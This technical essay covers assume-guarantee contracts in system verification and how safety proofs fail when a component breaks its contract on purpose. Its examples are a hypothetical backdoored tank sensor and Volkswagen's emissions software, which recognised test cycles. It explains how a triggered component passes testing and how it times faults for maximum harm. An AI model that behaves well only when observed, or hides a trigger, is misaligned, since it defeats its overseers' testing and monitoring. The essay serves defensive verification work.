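# Proving a system safe when one component may break its contract on purpose

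## How a system is proved safe from the contracts of its parts

Compositional verification is a family of methods for proving a large system safe by reasoning about its parts one at a time. Engineers apply it to aircraft, cars, computer chips and communication protocols, mainly because the whole system can have too many states to check at once. If each of n parts can be in K states, the whole can be in as many as Kⁿ, so ten parts with a thousand states each can give 10³⁰ combinations. Namjoshi and Trefler (2000), in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning*, call this state explosion one of the main obstacles to wider use of automatic checking. Carmakers and aircraft makers also have a commercial motive, because they buy whole subsystems from suppliers. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, describe how errors in this arrangement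 surfaced late, during integration, and caused delays and extra cost. Their remedy was to give every part a contract that states what the part may assume about its surroundings and what it must then guarantee. Engineers then derive the safety of the whole from the contracts, without examining everything at once.

Such a proof depends on every part keeping its contract. The familiar problem is a part that wears out or has a bug. A harder case is a part that keeps its contract when tested but breaks it when it matters, because someone built it to do so or because it learned to.

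### Components, behaviours and contracts

The definitions in common use treat everything as a set. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023), which presents a software tool for calculating with contracts, restates them. A behaviour is one complete history of the system, giving the value of every variable at every moment. A component is the set M of behaviours that an observer could see with that component in place. For instance, a valve that never opens more than halfway is the set of all histories in which its opening stays at or below one half, whatever the rest of the system does. Joining two components means taking the intersection of their sets, M₁ ∩ M₂, since a history can occur in the joint system only if both components allow it.

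A contract is a pair (A, G) of sets of histories. The assumption A contains the histories in which the surroundings behave as the component needs, and the guarantee G contains those in which the component does its job. A component E is a valid environment for the contract when E ⊆ A. A component M implements the contract when M ∩ E ⊆ G for every valid environment E. Benveniste and colleagues give a shorter, equivalent test, M ∩ A ⊆ G, which can also be written as M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A is the set of histories outside A. This means that every history the component can produce either satisfies the guarantee or falls outside the assumption.

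A component automatically satisfies its contract in any history outside the contract's assumption. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin, 2021) formalises the theory in Coq, a program that checks proofs, and applies the same rule to states. This rule is how a contract divides responsibility. *Conditions of contracts for separating responsibilities in heterogeneous systems* (Westman and Nyberg, 2017) illustrates this with an electric level meter. A float in a tank moves a slider along a resistor, a battery supplies 5 volts, and the meter converts the resulting voltage into a displayed level. The meter's contract guarantees that the displayed level equals the level in the tank, on the assumption that the voltage corresponds to that level. If the battery runs down, the display is wrong, but the meter has still kept its contract because the assumption no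 longer holds.

The same definitions now apply to AI agents, which are language models that act by calling software tools. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) give the example of an agent that must keep refunds within an authorised limit, assuming that a policy service supplies valid authorisation. Their monitor reports failed assumptions separately from violated guarantees, so an operator can tell whether the fault lies with the agent or with something it relies on.

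The word "every" in the definition is just as important. If one history in M lies inside A but outside G, M does not implement the contract, however rare that history is.

### From two contracts to one system

Write {f} M {g} for the claim that M delivers g whenever f holds. The basic rule for two components, in the form that Namjoshi and Trefler give, is:

If {f} M₁ {h} and {h} M₂ {g}, then {f} M₁ ∥ M₂ {g}.

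Here M₁ ∥ M₂ means the two components running together. If the outside assumption f holds, M₁ guarantees an intermediate property h, and given h, M₂ guarantees g, the property the system needs. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Dardik and Kang, 2025) calls h a bridge. A good bridge can be hard to find.

The rule works only if h contains everything that M₂ relies on. Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026), in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, study a warehouse robot whose perception module locates people accurately only while the robot turns slowly. A controller that meets its own written requirements can still turn the robot too fast, which spoils the perception data and lets the robot pass too close to a worker. The system then fails even though each component meets its own specification. Unit tests that use idealised versions of the neighbouring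 components miss this problem, because the idealised versions have no assumptions to break. Damera, Matheu and Baras compute the controller's contract from the contracts of the system and the neighbouring components, so that it includes the neighbours' assumptions. This method fixes a contract that omits an assumption, but it doesn't protect against a component that breaks a correct contract.

The algebra of contracts barely accounts for a component that may break its contract on purpose. Incer and colleagues' formula for composition includes what they call failure terms, which cover histories in which a component's assumptions held but the component did not meet its guarantees. Their tool uses these terms in intermediate steps and then drops them, which is legitimate because components that keep their contracts never produce such histories. But the resulting contract doesn't describe what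 happens in those histories.

Components often depend on each other. For example, a controller may rely on a sensor that works only while the controller keeps the machine within the sensor's range. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) uses two tiny processes to show when such mutual reliance is sound. One process keeps copying the variable d into the variable c, the other keeps copying c into d, and both variables start at 0. Mutual reliance is sound for the property "always 0". The process that writes c keeps it at 0 if d stays at 0, the process that writes d keeps it at 0 if c stays at 0, and together they keep both at 0. It is unsound for the property "eventually 1". Each process makes its own variable reach 1 if the other variable does, but both variables stay at 0 forever.

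The two properties differ because "always 0" can fail only at a definite step, when some variable changes. The process that makes the earliest change does so while its own assumption still holds, so it has broken its contract, which contradicts the premise. "Eventually 1" fails only if the change never happens, so there is no step at which a process first breaks its contract. Computer scientists call a property that can fail only at a definite step a safety property. For their composition rule, Abadi and Lamport therefore read a contract more strictly than "A implies G", requiring the guarantee to stay true at least one step longer than the assumption.

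Namjoshi and Trefler state a circular rule of this kind. Suppose that M₁ makes g₁ true at each step provided that g₂ held at all earlier steps, and that M₂ makes g₂ true at each step provided that g₁ held at all earlier steps. Then g₁ and g₂ always hold. The proof is by induction. Both properties hold at step 0 because there are no earlier steps. If both held at every step before step i, then both hold at step i by the two premises.

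Arguments by induction over time go back at least to Misra and Chandy in 1981. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) presents Timepiece, a tool whose contracts include time explicitly. Pacti takes a cautious approach and does not allow two components to be composed when the assumptions of each depend on outputs of the other.

### A tank that should not overflow

In this example, a water tank overflows at level 100. Time is divided into steps. At the start of step t, the water level is xₜ and the sensor's reading is rₜ. Three components have contracts.

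| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | xₜ is below 100 | rₜ is within 2 of xₜ |
| Controller | none | the inlet is shut during step t if rₜ is 90 or more |
| Inlet | none | adds at most 3 per step when open and nothing when shut |

The sensor is accurate only while the tank has not overflowed, and the tank avoids overflowing only because the sensor is accurate. A step-by-step argument resolves this circularity.

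The claim is that the level always stays below 95, given that it starts there. Suppose that xₜ < 95 at some step t. Then xₜ is below 100, so the sensor's assumption holds and the reading is within 2 of the true level. There are two cases:

- The inlet is open during step t. The controller would have shut it at a reading of 90 or more, so rₜ < 90 and hence xₜ < 92. The inlet adds at most 3, so xₜ₊₁ < 95.
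- The inlet is shut during step t. Nothing flows in, so xₜ₊₁ ≤ xₜ < 95.

Either way, the level is below 95 at the next step, so by induction it is below 95 at every step. Dardik and Kang describe this pattern as the inductive invariant method, in which one finds a statement that is true at the start, that every step preserves, and that implies safety. Here the statement is "the level is below 95", which leaves 5 units to spare.

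One added line in the sensor's software can make it report 50 under a certain rare condition, regardless of the true level. If that condition arises when the level is 89 and persists, the controller receives 50 and leaves the inlet open, and the level rises to 92. The controller does the same after the next two readings, and the level rises to 95 and then 98. After the fourth reading of 50, the level reaches 101 and the tank overflows.

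The controller kept its contract, which required it to shut the inlet at readings of 90 or more, because no such reading arrived. The inlet also kept its contract, never adding more than 3 in a step. An investigator with only the controller's log would find four readings of 50 and four correct decisions. The proof was also correct, since it established that the level stays below 95 *if* all three contracts hold. A slight under-report would have used up only some of the 5 spare units, but an error of 39 far exceeds them.

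### Random faults, Byzantine faults and selective violation

The rare condition in the sensor's software is a trigger, meaning an input, time or circumstance that makes a component start breaking its contract. The payload is what the component does from then on, in this case reporting 50. A backdoor is a trigger and payload hidden inside a component.

Unlike a deliberate fault, a random fault is no more likely to happen when it would do the most harm. Corrosion, a loose wire or a stray particle simply makes a component fail at some rate. Engineers have good tools for such faults, and most of these tools assume that the faults are independent. Benveniste and colleagues give the example of a control unit and a monitoring unit that can each fail independently. If the control unit fails, the monitor shuts down the output when it would be dangerous, and the combined contract assumes that the two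 units never fail together. That can be a reasonable assumption for random faults. If each unit is faulty in one hour out of 10,000 and the faults are independent, both are faulty in one hour out of 100 million. This calculation doesn't hold if whoever designed one fault could also time it to coincide with the other.

A component with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including sending different messages to different parties. The term comes from research on agreement among computers. It describes the behavior a proof must allow for and doesn't imply that the component hides anything, since a Byzantine component may output nonsense from the day it is installed.

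A component violates its contract selectively when it keeps the contract on tested or observed inputs and breaks it on others, whether by design or because it learned to. A proof that allows the component arbitrary behaviour also covers selective violation. But selective violation is harder to detect by testing than an ordinary fault. Tests usually reveal a corroded sensor, while a sensor with an added line of code that breaks the contract on a trigger shows no violation until that trigger occurs.

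### What passed tests establish

A claim that a component implements a contract covers every episode the component can produce, so a sample of episodes cannot establish it, as Damera and colleagues point out. A sample can only bound the probability of a violation under the system's operating conditions, and only if it reflects those conditions. Monitoring the component in service has a similar limit because, as Xiao and colleagues note, a running session shows only one of the component's possible behaviours.

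Suppose a component breaks its contract on a fraction p of inputs. Then n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper bound of roughly 3/n, so after 3,000 clean tests an engineer can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

That is already a weak result for many purposes. A sensor that takes a reading every second and fails on 0.1% of them fails about 86 times a day. More tests will lower the bound, but it will still apply only to the distribution from which the testers drew their inputs. If the trigger is a date next March and all the tests take place this year, the failure rate on test inputs is zero and the bound is correct, but the component will still break its contract in March.

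Random tests seldom hit the trigger, even when they could in principle reach it. Suppose that the tank sensor accepts a 64-bit code with each request and under-reports only when the code has one particular value. Someone who knows that value can trigger the under-reporting with one request. But there are 2⁶⁴ codes, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so a trillion random tests would hit the trigger with a probability of about 10¹² / 2⁶⁴, or 5 in 100 million. At a million tests per second, those trillion tests would take eleven and a half days, and reaching an even chance of finding the trigger would take about 400,000 years.

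Random testing gives good evidence that a component is free of faults that occur about as often in tests as in use. A fault that occurs only on a trigger can be much more frequent in use than in tests, and the trigger's designer can make this difference as large as the range of possible inputs allows.

### Proofs, tests and assumptions in one argument

Real safety arguments mix several kinds of evidence. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that accepts three kinds of support for a contract: a proof checked by the proof assistant Lean, a batch of simulated tests, or a bare statement that the contract holds. The tool combines them and prints an assurance case, a structured argument that traces the system-level guarantee back to each piece of evidence.

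Their case study is automatic emergency braking. A car must always stay more than 5 metres behind the car in front. It has a radar, a laser and a camera to measure the distance, and a filter passes on the median of the three readings. A second filter commands full braking when the reported distance is too small for the current speed. The assurance case rests on this evidence:

| Contract | Evidence |
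|---|---|
| Median filter outputs the median of its inputs | Lean proof |
| Safety filter brakes fully when the reported distance is too small | Lean proof |
| Radar is accurate if the car in front is wide enough | assumed |
| Laser is accurate in clear weather | assumed |
| Perception is accurate in all remaining conditions | simulated tests: 3,446 passes, 197 failures |
| Speedometer is exact | assumed |
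| Full braking slows the car by a set amount | assumed, with probability 99% |

The software draws the test scenes independently from a description of traffic and weather. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard statistical formula, then converts the counts into a lower bound. If there are no failures, this bound is the one derived above for clean tests.

The guarantee improves when testing is limited to the conditions where perception hasn't been proved accurate. When the car in front is wide and the weather is clear, which covers 35% of cases, the radar and laser contracts both apply, and a proof shows that perception is accurate. The whole testing budget can then go to the other 65%. Overall, perception is then shown to be accurate with probability at least 95.59%. Adding the braking figure of 99% and subtracting 100% gives 94.59% for the complete system, at 99.8% confidence. Testing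 perception across all conditions, without the manufacturers' guarantees, gives 91.55% for the same eight hours of computing.

A selective violator undermines some of these kinds of evidence much more than others, and it undermines the Lean proofs least. The proof about the safety filter covers every input, so if the car runs the code that was proved, the filter cannot contain a hidden trigger. But the proof is about the *reported* distance. If perception reports a safe gap that does not exist, the theorem still holds and the car does not brake, just as the tank controller did not shut the inlet.

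The median of three numbers always lies between any two of them, so the median filter's output is accurate whenever the radar and the laser both are, whatever the camera reports. The camera relies on machine learning, and Vin and colleagues give it no contract. A backdoor in the camera would therefore do no harm in the 35% of cases that the proof covers, but this protection depends on trusting the other two sensors.

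The tests are much more vulnerable to a component that breaks its contract on purpose. If the description of traffic and weather never generates a trigger, that trigger will never appear in the tests. The tests also never use the devices a supplier would ship, because the simulated sensors are short programs that add errors to the true distance. Vin and colleagues state that their result is sound for the simulated system and leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

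Nothing protects the proof when a component violates a contract that was simply assumed. If the radar violates its contract in clear weather, the proof for those conditions no longer applies, although the laser and the camera may happen to keep the system safe. The speedometer has no such backup, and the safety filter needs its output to decide when a gap is too small. The 99% figure for the brakes is also vulnerable if it comes from outside testing, as the authors suggest it could, because it would then be a frequency measured under the test conditions and may not hold outside them.

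Adding the probabilities that two components meet their contracts and subtracting 1 gives a valid lower bound on the probability that both do, even when their failures coincide. A violator therefore cannot invalidate this step by timing two failures together. It can only make the input probabilities wrong. The combined confidence level is less robust, because the tool multiplies 99.9% by 99.9%, which assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent. That assumption is doubtful if, for example, one supplier makes both the radar and the brakes and provides the data for both.

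## What a contract proof still guarantees once an assumption is broken

In reactive synthesis, engineers write a contract (A, G), and a program constructs a controller that satisfies "if A then G" however its surroundings behave. The controller is correct by construction, but once A fails, the formula no longer requires G. A human designer would usually make the controller do something sensible in that case, whereas a synthesis program adds nothing that the formula does not require.

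### How one violation releases other components

A contract of the form "if assumption A holds, then guarantee G holds" is satisfied whatever the controller does once A has failed. Logicians call the contract vacuously true in that case. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) imagine a flight control system that must serve arriving planes on time, assuming that fewer than 100 arrive at once. If 101 arrive, a controller that stops serving planes altogether still satisfies its specification.

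Real synthesis tools produce such controllers. *Robustness in the presence of liveness* describes one for five philosophers around a table, where no two neighbours may eat at the same time. The controller must let every hungry philosopher eat eventually, assuming that anyone who eats eventually loses her appetite. If philosopher 1 never loses her appetite, the controller lets her and philosopher 3 eat forever, and the other three starve. Philosophers 2 and 5 sit next to philosopher 1, so they would starve anyway. But philosopher 4 could have taken turns with philosopher 3, and she starves only because the formula no longer requires the controller to feed her once the assumption is broken.

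One violation can release every component further down a chain of contracts. Suppose M₁ must deliver h, M₂ must deliver g if it receives h, and M₃'s contract applies only if it receives g. If M₁ fails to deliver h, M₂ no longer has to deliver g, and if it doesn't, M₃ has no obligations either. An auditor who checked M₂ and M₃ would find that both had kept their contracts.

In the tank example, the controller's and inlet's guarantees still apply after a false sensor reading, because neither contract contains an assumption. If the controller's contract had instead required it to keep the level below 95, assuming that readings are accurate to within 2, a single bad reading would have allowed it to leave the inlet open permanently without breaking the contract. It therefore helps to state a component's guarantee in terms of the inputs it actually receives, even though doing so did not keep the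 tank safe.

A controller can also cause its own assumption to fail. Bloem and colleagues describe a specification that requires a grant in the step after every request, assuming that requests keep coming and that nobody repeats a request before a grant. A controller that never grants anything makes this assumption impossible to keep, and so satisfies the specification. Synthesis from GR(1) formulas rules this out by requiring a controller to keep its safety guarantees for at least as long as its surroundings keep their safety assumptions, much as in Abadi and Lamport's stricter reading of a contract. GR(1) is a restricted class of formulas for which efficient synthesis algorithms exist. The requirement no longer rules out the controller that never grants if the specification asks for a grant "eventually" instead of "in the next step", because there is then no step at which the controller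 breaks its guarantee before the assumption fails.

### Surviving a bounded number of violations

One repair is to require the guarantee even when the assumption fails a few times. Ehlers and Topcu (2014), whose method Bloem and colleagues describe, synthesise k-resilient controllers, which keep their guarantees in full if at most k violations occur between violation-free periods long enough for the system to recover. When tolerating violations of one assumption rules out tolerating violations of another, the method lists the best available combinations for the designer to choose from.

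The tank is 1-resilient if it also drains by at least 1 unit per step while the inlet is shut. With accurate readings, the level stays below 95. One false low reading at the worst moment opens the inlet for one step, which leaves the level below 98. Accurate readings then keep the inlet shut until the level falls below 92, and after three steps it is below 95 again. The tank therefore stays safe indefinitely with one false reading in every four. Two in a row can make it unsafe, because they can raise the level from just under 95 to just under 101.

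So a fault rate of 25% is harmless if the faults are spread out, but two adjacent faults can be enough to overflow the tank. Suppose a sensor takes one reading per second and gives a false one at random once in 10,000 readings. Two false readings in a row will occur about once in three years, usually when the tank is nowhere near full. A sensor programmed to overflow the tank needs only two false readings in its lifetime, and its programmer will place them together when the tank is nearly full. The sensor can prepare for this without breaking its contract. At a true level of 91.9 it may report 89.9, which is within the permitted error of 2. The controller leaves the inlet open, and the level rises to 94.9. Two false readings of 50 then keep the inlet open while the level rises to 97.9 and then 100.9.

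A controller with a lower threshold tolerates more false readings in a row. If the controller shuts the inlet at readings of T or more, the level stays below T + 5 while readings are accurate, and k false readings in a row add at most 3k. The tank is therefore safe if T + 5 + 3k ≤ 100. A threshold of 89 tolerates two false readings in a row, and 86 tolerates three. Tolerating ten would take a threshold of 65, which would normally leave about a third of the tank empty. *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (2017) reports a similar trade-off between resilience and the quality of a controller's behaviour.

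Whoever chooses k must have a reason to think the violations will stop at k. There may well be one if the violations come from interference on a cable, but not if they come from a sensor programmed to overflow the tank, since it can continue to k + 1.

### Guarantees that weaken with the violation

Other repairs do not need a fixed k. Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, propose that a small violation of the assumption should lead to at most a small violation of the guarantee. To define "small" without asking the designer for numbers, they replace true and false with five truth values. For the statement "p holds at every step" the values are:

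| Truth value | How often p holds |
|---|---|
| 1111 | at every step |
| 0111 | at all but finitely many steps |
| 0011 | infinitely often, but it also fails infinitely often |
| 0001 | at least once, but only finitely often |
| 0000 | never |

In this logic, "If A then G" is fully true when G's value is at least as high as A's. Nayak, Neider and Zimmermann (2022) show in *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis* that synthesis with this logic is asymptotically no harder than with ordinary temporal logic, even for controllers that adapt at run time.

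Let A be "the readings are always accurate" and G be "the level is always below 100". If the sensor gives two false readings in its lifetime, A has the value 0111, so G need only have the value 0111 too. The tank may then overflow any number of times, as long as the overflows eventually stop. *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues, 2012) describes an extension of the synthesis tool RATSY that gives a similar assurance, that finitely many violations of safety assumptions cause only finitely many violations of safety guarantees. This is useful when the failures are dropped messages or late replies, but not when even one failure would be an accident.

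The adaptive controllers of Nayak and colleagues detect when the environment makes a move that is not the worst possible, and use it to reach a higher truth value than the worst case allows. The approach suits noise and intermittent disturbances. A component that times its actions to do the most harm will not make such moves when they matter, so the controller achieves only its worst-case value.

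Counting errors gives a finer measure. Bloem, Greimel and colleagues, in *Synthesizing Robust Systems*, call a controller k-robust if, at every point of every run,

system errors ≤ k × environment errors + d

for some constant d. They compare three controllers that share a resource between two clients. Each controller must answer a request in the next step and never serve both clients at once, and it may assume that the clients never ask at the same time. All three satisfy the specification. But one of them, which came from an existing synthesis tool, can fail forever after a single double request. Another serves neither client when both ask, making two errors for each error by the clients, and the best serves one of them and so makes only one.

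This measure still concerns the long run, because d allows a fixed number of errors whatever the surroundings do, and one overflow fits within that number. A designer can assign an overflow a higher cost than other errors, but limiting the ratio of costs does not rule out a single high-cost error.

Another approach is to change the specification after a violation. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) takes a recorded violation, weakens the assumption until it permits what happened, and then weakens the guarantees as little as possible. One of its examples is an arbiter that grants two devices access to a shared bus, assuming that nobody locks the bus. When someone locks it, an earlier repair method drops both this assumption and the rule against granting access to a locked bus. Georgescu and colleagues point out that the weaker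 assumption "the bus always becomes available again" preserves all four original guarantees. In their five case studies, they found repairs that kept every guarantee.

The method needs a violation from which to derive a new assumption, so it gives no protection against the first one. A deliberate violator can also break the new assumption. In the bus example, no log could prove that the assumption had been broken, because a bus that has been locked for an hour may still become available in the next minute.

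### Assuming only what the interface makes unavoidable

All these repairs keep a weakened form of the suspect component's promise. The alternative is to delete the promise and recalculate what the proof still guarantees. An interface-only contract has no assumption and guarantees only what the component's physical or logical interface makes unavoidable. For the tank sensor, the guarantee could be that every reading is a number from 0 to 100, because the controller treats any other signal as 100.

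With this contract in place of the original one, the sensor may report 50 at every step, and the inlet may add 3 units at every step. All that remains of the system guarantee is

xₜ ≤ x₀ + 3t.

A tank that starts at level 40 still cannot overflow before step 20, but the proof no longer rules out overflow from then on. This weaker guarantee is useful if someone checks the level by eye every 15 steps and can shut off the water by hand. Deleting the controller's promise instead gives the same bound. Deleting the inlet's promise does too, if the limit of 3 comes from the width of the pipe and not from the valve. Any one of the three components can therefore overflow the tank on its own.

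The next question is what an additional part would have to promise to restore "never". Íncer Romeo, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and colleagues, in *Quotient for Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, derive a formula for this. Let C = (A, G) be the contract that the whole system must meet and C₁ = (A₁, G₁) the contract of the parts that already exist. Each guarantee is written so that it includes all histories outside its assumption. The contract of the missing part is then the quotient

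C / C₁ = (A ∩ G₁, (A₁ ∩ G) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G₁)).

The missing part may assume that the system's own assumption holds and that the existing parts meet their guarantees. It must provide the system's guarantee and satisfy the existing parts' assumptions. The quotient is the weakest contract that meets these requirements, and a component contract completes the design exactly when it is at least as strong as the quotient.

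Suppose the missing part is a mechanical float valve in the inlet pipe, which closes as the water lifts a float. The system must keep the level below 100, given that it starts below 95. If C₁ contains the sensor's original guarantee, the existing parts already guarantee a level below 95. Every history in A ∩ G₁ then lies in G, so the formula requires no guarantee from the float valve. An engineer trying to save money could cite this result as a reason to remove the valve.

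With the interface-only contract for the sensor, G₁ guarantees only that the pipe delivers at most 3 units per step. The quotient now requires the float valve to keep the level below 100 on that assumption. A valve that is fully closed whenever the level is 97 or more does this, because a step that starts below 97 adds at most 3 units and leaves the level below 100, and nothing flows in at 97 or above.

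Íncer Romeo and colleagues note that the quotient depends entirely on the existing parts meeting their contracts. They also define a "lower quotient", whose guarantees still hold when those parts fail. A lower quotient computed from the original contracts would require the float valve to keep the level below 95 whatever the other parts did.

| What the argument takes from the existing parts | What the float valve must promise |
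|---|---|
| the level stays below 95 | nothing |
| the pipe delivers at most 3 per step | the level stays below 100 |
| nothing (lower quotient) | the level stays below 95, however much water arrives |

No valve can meet the requirement in the last row, because no float closes fast enough against an unlimited inflow. The interface-only contract drops the assumption that the sensor is accurate but still assumes a fixed pipe width, which limits the inflow, so a valve that meets this contract can be built.

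Software can now do this calculation, which was once limited to small examples worked by hand. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) extends the Pacti tool to compute quotients for contracts about behaviour over time. In the paper's emergency-braking example, the car's speed in metres per second must never exceed the distance to an obstacle in metres, minus 1. The vehicle follows speed commands to within 0.5, so the supervising software only needs to keep the commanded speed at or below the distance minus 1.5. The 0.5 is part of the vehicle's guarantee, so the result no longer holds if the vehicle deviates by more than that.

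The float valve is now a trusted part, so the argument assumes that it meets its contract. That seems safer than trusting the sensor, because the valve has no software, no clock and no input except the water, which leaves few ways to hide a trigger. But if the sensor always reports 50, the tank depends on the valve alone and may overflow the first time the valve sticks.

### Components with goals of their own

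Ordinary synthesis treats the environment as an opponent whose only aim is to make the controller fail, and often no controller can win against it. Two lines of research therefore assume that the other components have goals of their own, and use those goals to rule out some hostile behaviour.

Chatterjee and Henzinger, in *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis*, design two processes at once, with specifications Φ₁ and Φ₂. They assume that each process tries first to satisfy its own specification and only second to violate the other's. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdzinski (2004), in *Games with Secure Equilibria*, had introduced this order of priorities for two-player games. The finished processes P₁′ and P₂′ must meet three conditions:

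- P₁′ satisfies Φ₂ → Φ₁ together with the original, unrestricted second process.
- P₂′ satisfies Φ₁ → Φ₂ together with the original, unrestricted first process.
- P₁′ and P₂′ together satisfy both Φ₁ and Φ₂.

"Assume-Guarantee Synthesis" uses mutual exclusion as its example. Two programs share a resource. They must never use it at the same time, and each must eventually get it after asking. If the synthesis program treats the two as full collaborators, it may return a solution in which one program gets its turn only if the other keeps asking. If it treats them as enemies, no solution exists. Assume-guarantee synthesis finds Peterson's protocol, a textbook solution.

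The protection depends on each process putting its own specification first. If the second process is willing to violate Φ₂ to harm the first, then Φ₂ → Φ₁ is vacuously true and P₁′ has no remaining guarantee. A program that ignores the protocol and seizes the resource while the other is using it also breaks its own specification. The theory assumes that it will not do this, because the other process could retaliate by making it fail. But retaliation would not deter a component built for a single act of sabotage. The tank sensor's specification is to report accurately, and the programmer of a sensor with a backdoor loses nothing they value when it reports inaccurately.

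Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig (2009), in *Rational Synthesis*, allow arbitrary goals, but the designer must supply them. The input is one formula for the system's objective and one for each agent in its surroundings. The output is a system together with a suggested strategy for each agent, chosen so that no agent gains by departing from it. They consider three versions of "no agent gains":

- **Nash equilibrium:** no agent gains by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs.
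- **Dominant strategies:** an agent never loses by following its strategy, whatever the others do.
- **Subgame-perfect equilibrium:** the strategies remain an equilibrium after any history of play.

*Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (2020) distinguishes this cooperative setting from a non-cooperative one, where the agents may settle on any equilibrium and the system must work under all of them.

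In their example, two computers share files. Each computer's goal is to download again and again. Uploading does not itself serve that goal, but a download succeeds only if the other computer uploads, so neither can guarantee its goal if the other acts as an enemy. If computer 0 uploads in the first step and then copies whatever computer 1 did in the previous step, computer 1 must keep uploading to keep downloading, which lets computer 0 keep downloading too.

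Now suppose the designer was wrong and computer 1's real goal is to cut computer 0 off. Computer 1 never uploads. Computer 0 uploads once, receives nothing and stops. Computer 0's strategy limits its loss to one upload, but it fails to achieve its objective of downloading again and again.

Rational synthesis can also fail with an honest component. Bloem and colleagues point out that it does not guarantee that the system still works if a component switches to a different behaviour that also satisfies its specification. Assume-guarantee synthesis does guarantee this, so it suits components that different suppliers may replace.

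Both methods consider only behaviour of the environment that serves the stated goals. *As Soon as Possible but Rationally* (2024) describes rational synthesis as covering behaviour guided by the agents' goals, not every behaviour they could show. This restriction can be reasonable when the goals are commercial and public. If a component has a hidden trigger, its supplier has not disclosed its real purpose, so the designer does not have a correct formula for its goal.

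### Assigning blame after a failure

Contracts also help investigators find the component at fault. Graebener, Incer and Murray, in *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems*, start from a recorded run in which the system's assumptions held but one of its guarantees failed. Each component's contract then has one of three results:

| Result | Assumption | Guarantee |
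|---|---|---|
| FAIL | held | failed |
| ACTIVE | held | held |
| IDLE | failed | not required |

Only FAIL indicates blame. The software also records which component-level conditions it used to derive each system guarantee, so investigators can go directly to the few conditions behind the failure without being distracted by any unrelated errors in the log. Engineers can run the same analysis before deployment to decide which variables to record.

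In the original tank run, the sensor's contract evaluates to FAIL at each of the four false readings, while the controller's and inlet's contracts evaluate to ACTIVE. Once the tank overflows, the sensor's assumption that the level is below 100 no longer holds, and its contract becomes IDLE. An investigator who checks only whether the level was below 100 throughout the run will therefore get IDLE for the whole run and will not blame the sensor for the overflow it caused. Evaluating the contract at each step avoids this mistake.

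The investigator also needs to know the true level, and a log of only the sensor's readings can't show whether they were accurate. A flow meter on the inlet would help, since it would show 3 units entering at each step while the sensor's reading stayed at 50. The investigator would then have to trust the meter.

A FAIL result shows which component failed but not why. A corroded sensor and a sabotaged one can produce the same log. Graebener and colleagues state that their method cannot detect a component failure that doesn't cause the system to fail. With the float valve fitted, a sensor could report 50 for years while the valve kept the level below 100, and nobody would investigate until the valve stuck. Finding the false readings earlier requires a runtime monitor, which checks the contract while the system operates.

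Blame can still make later violations less likely. In *The Algebra of Contracts*, Incer Romeo (2022) describes contracts as the technical counterpart of the legal obligations in a supply chain. A supplier that expects to be held liable for a proven violation has a reason to test more carefully and not to cheat. This deters a supplier only if investigators can identify it and it has more to lose than to gain. After one violation, the operator can also remove the same model of sensor from other tanks. That may not help if every copy is set to trigger on the same date, because all the tanks may overflow before anyone has a log to examine.

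## Diesel engine software that recognised the emissions test

The tank sensor that reports 50 is invented, but Volkswagen sold cars with software that worked on the same principle. In 2015 the company admitted installing software in 11 million diesel vehicles to deceive emissions tests, according to Digi.no's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*, a Norwegian news report. The component at fault was the engine control unit, a small computer that reads the engine's sensors and decides, among other things, when and how much fuel to inject. It had to keep the exhaust within the legal limits for nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of pollutants typical of diesel engines, but it met those limits in the laboratory and exceeded them on the road.

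In some cases the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017), the most detailed public account of the software, takes this figure from a legal complaint by the State of New York.

### How the software ruled out a test

Regulators test a car on a chassis dynamometer, which holds the car in place while its wheels turn. The driver follows a published speed profile second by second. The American city cycle, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 km. Publishing the profile makes the test fair and repeatable, but it also means the manufacturer knows exactly which inputs the regulator will use.

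Contag and colleagues reconstructed Volkswagen's software from firmware, the program stored in the control unit, and from technical documents that car-tuning enthusiasts trade online. One variable, named the "acoustic condition" in the documents, records whether a test could be under way. When the engine starts, the software sets it to "test" if the coolant, fuel and oil are between −50 and 140 °C and the air pressure is at least 795 hPa, roughly the pressure at 2,000 metres. Nearly every start meets these conditions. The software then checks for signs that the car is not being tested.

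The most elaborate check, which first appears in firmware from May 2007, uses time and distance. The unit stores pairs of curves, each giving the shortest and longest distance a car on a certain test could have covered after t seconds. If the car's distance falls outside this range even once, the software rules out that test for the rest of the drive. Once it has ruled out every stored test, it switches to road mode. A car on a motorway at 120 km/h covers the 17.77 km of FTP-75 in under nine minutes, while the test takes 31, so it leaves that test's range early.

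Later versions stored up to ten corridors. Some were so loose that a car in ordinary traffic might have stayed inside them, and one matched ten official cycles. For these corridors, the software also checked the steering wheel, which a driver on a dynamometer has no reason to turn. If the wheel was more than 20° off centre for over a second, the software ruled out a test. Contag and colleagues found this check in four firmware images for the Volkswagen Passat, apparently released in December 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating the company's emissions.

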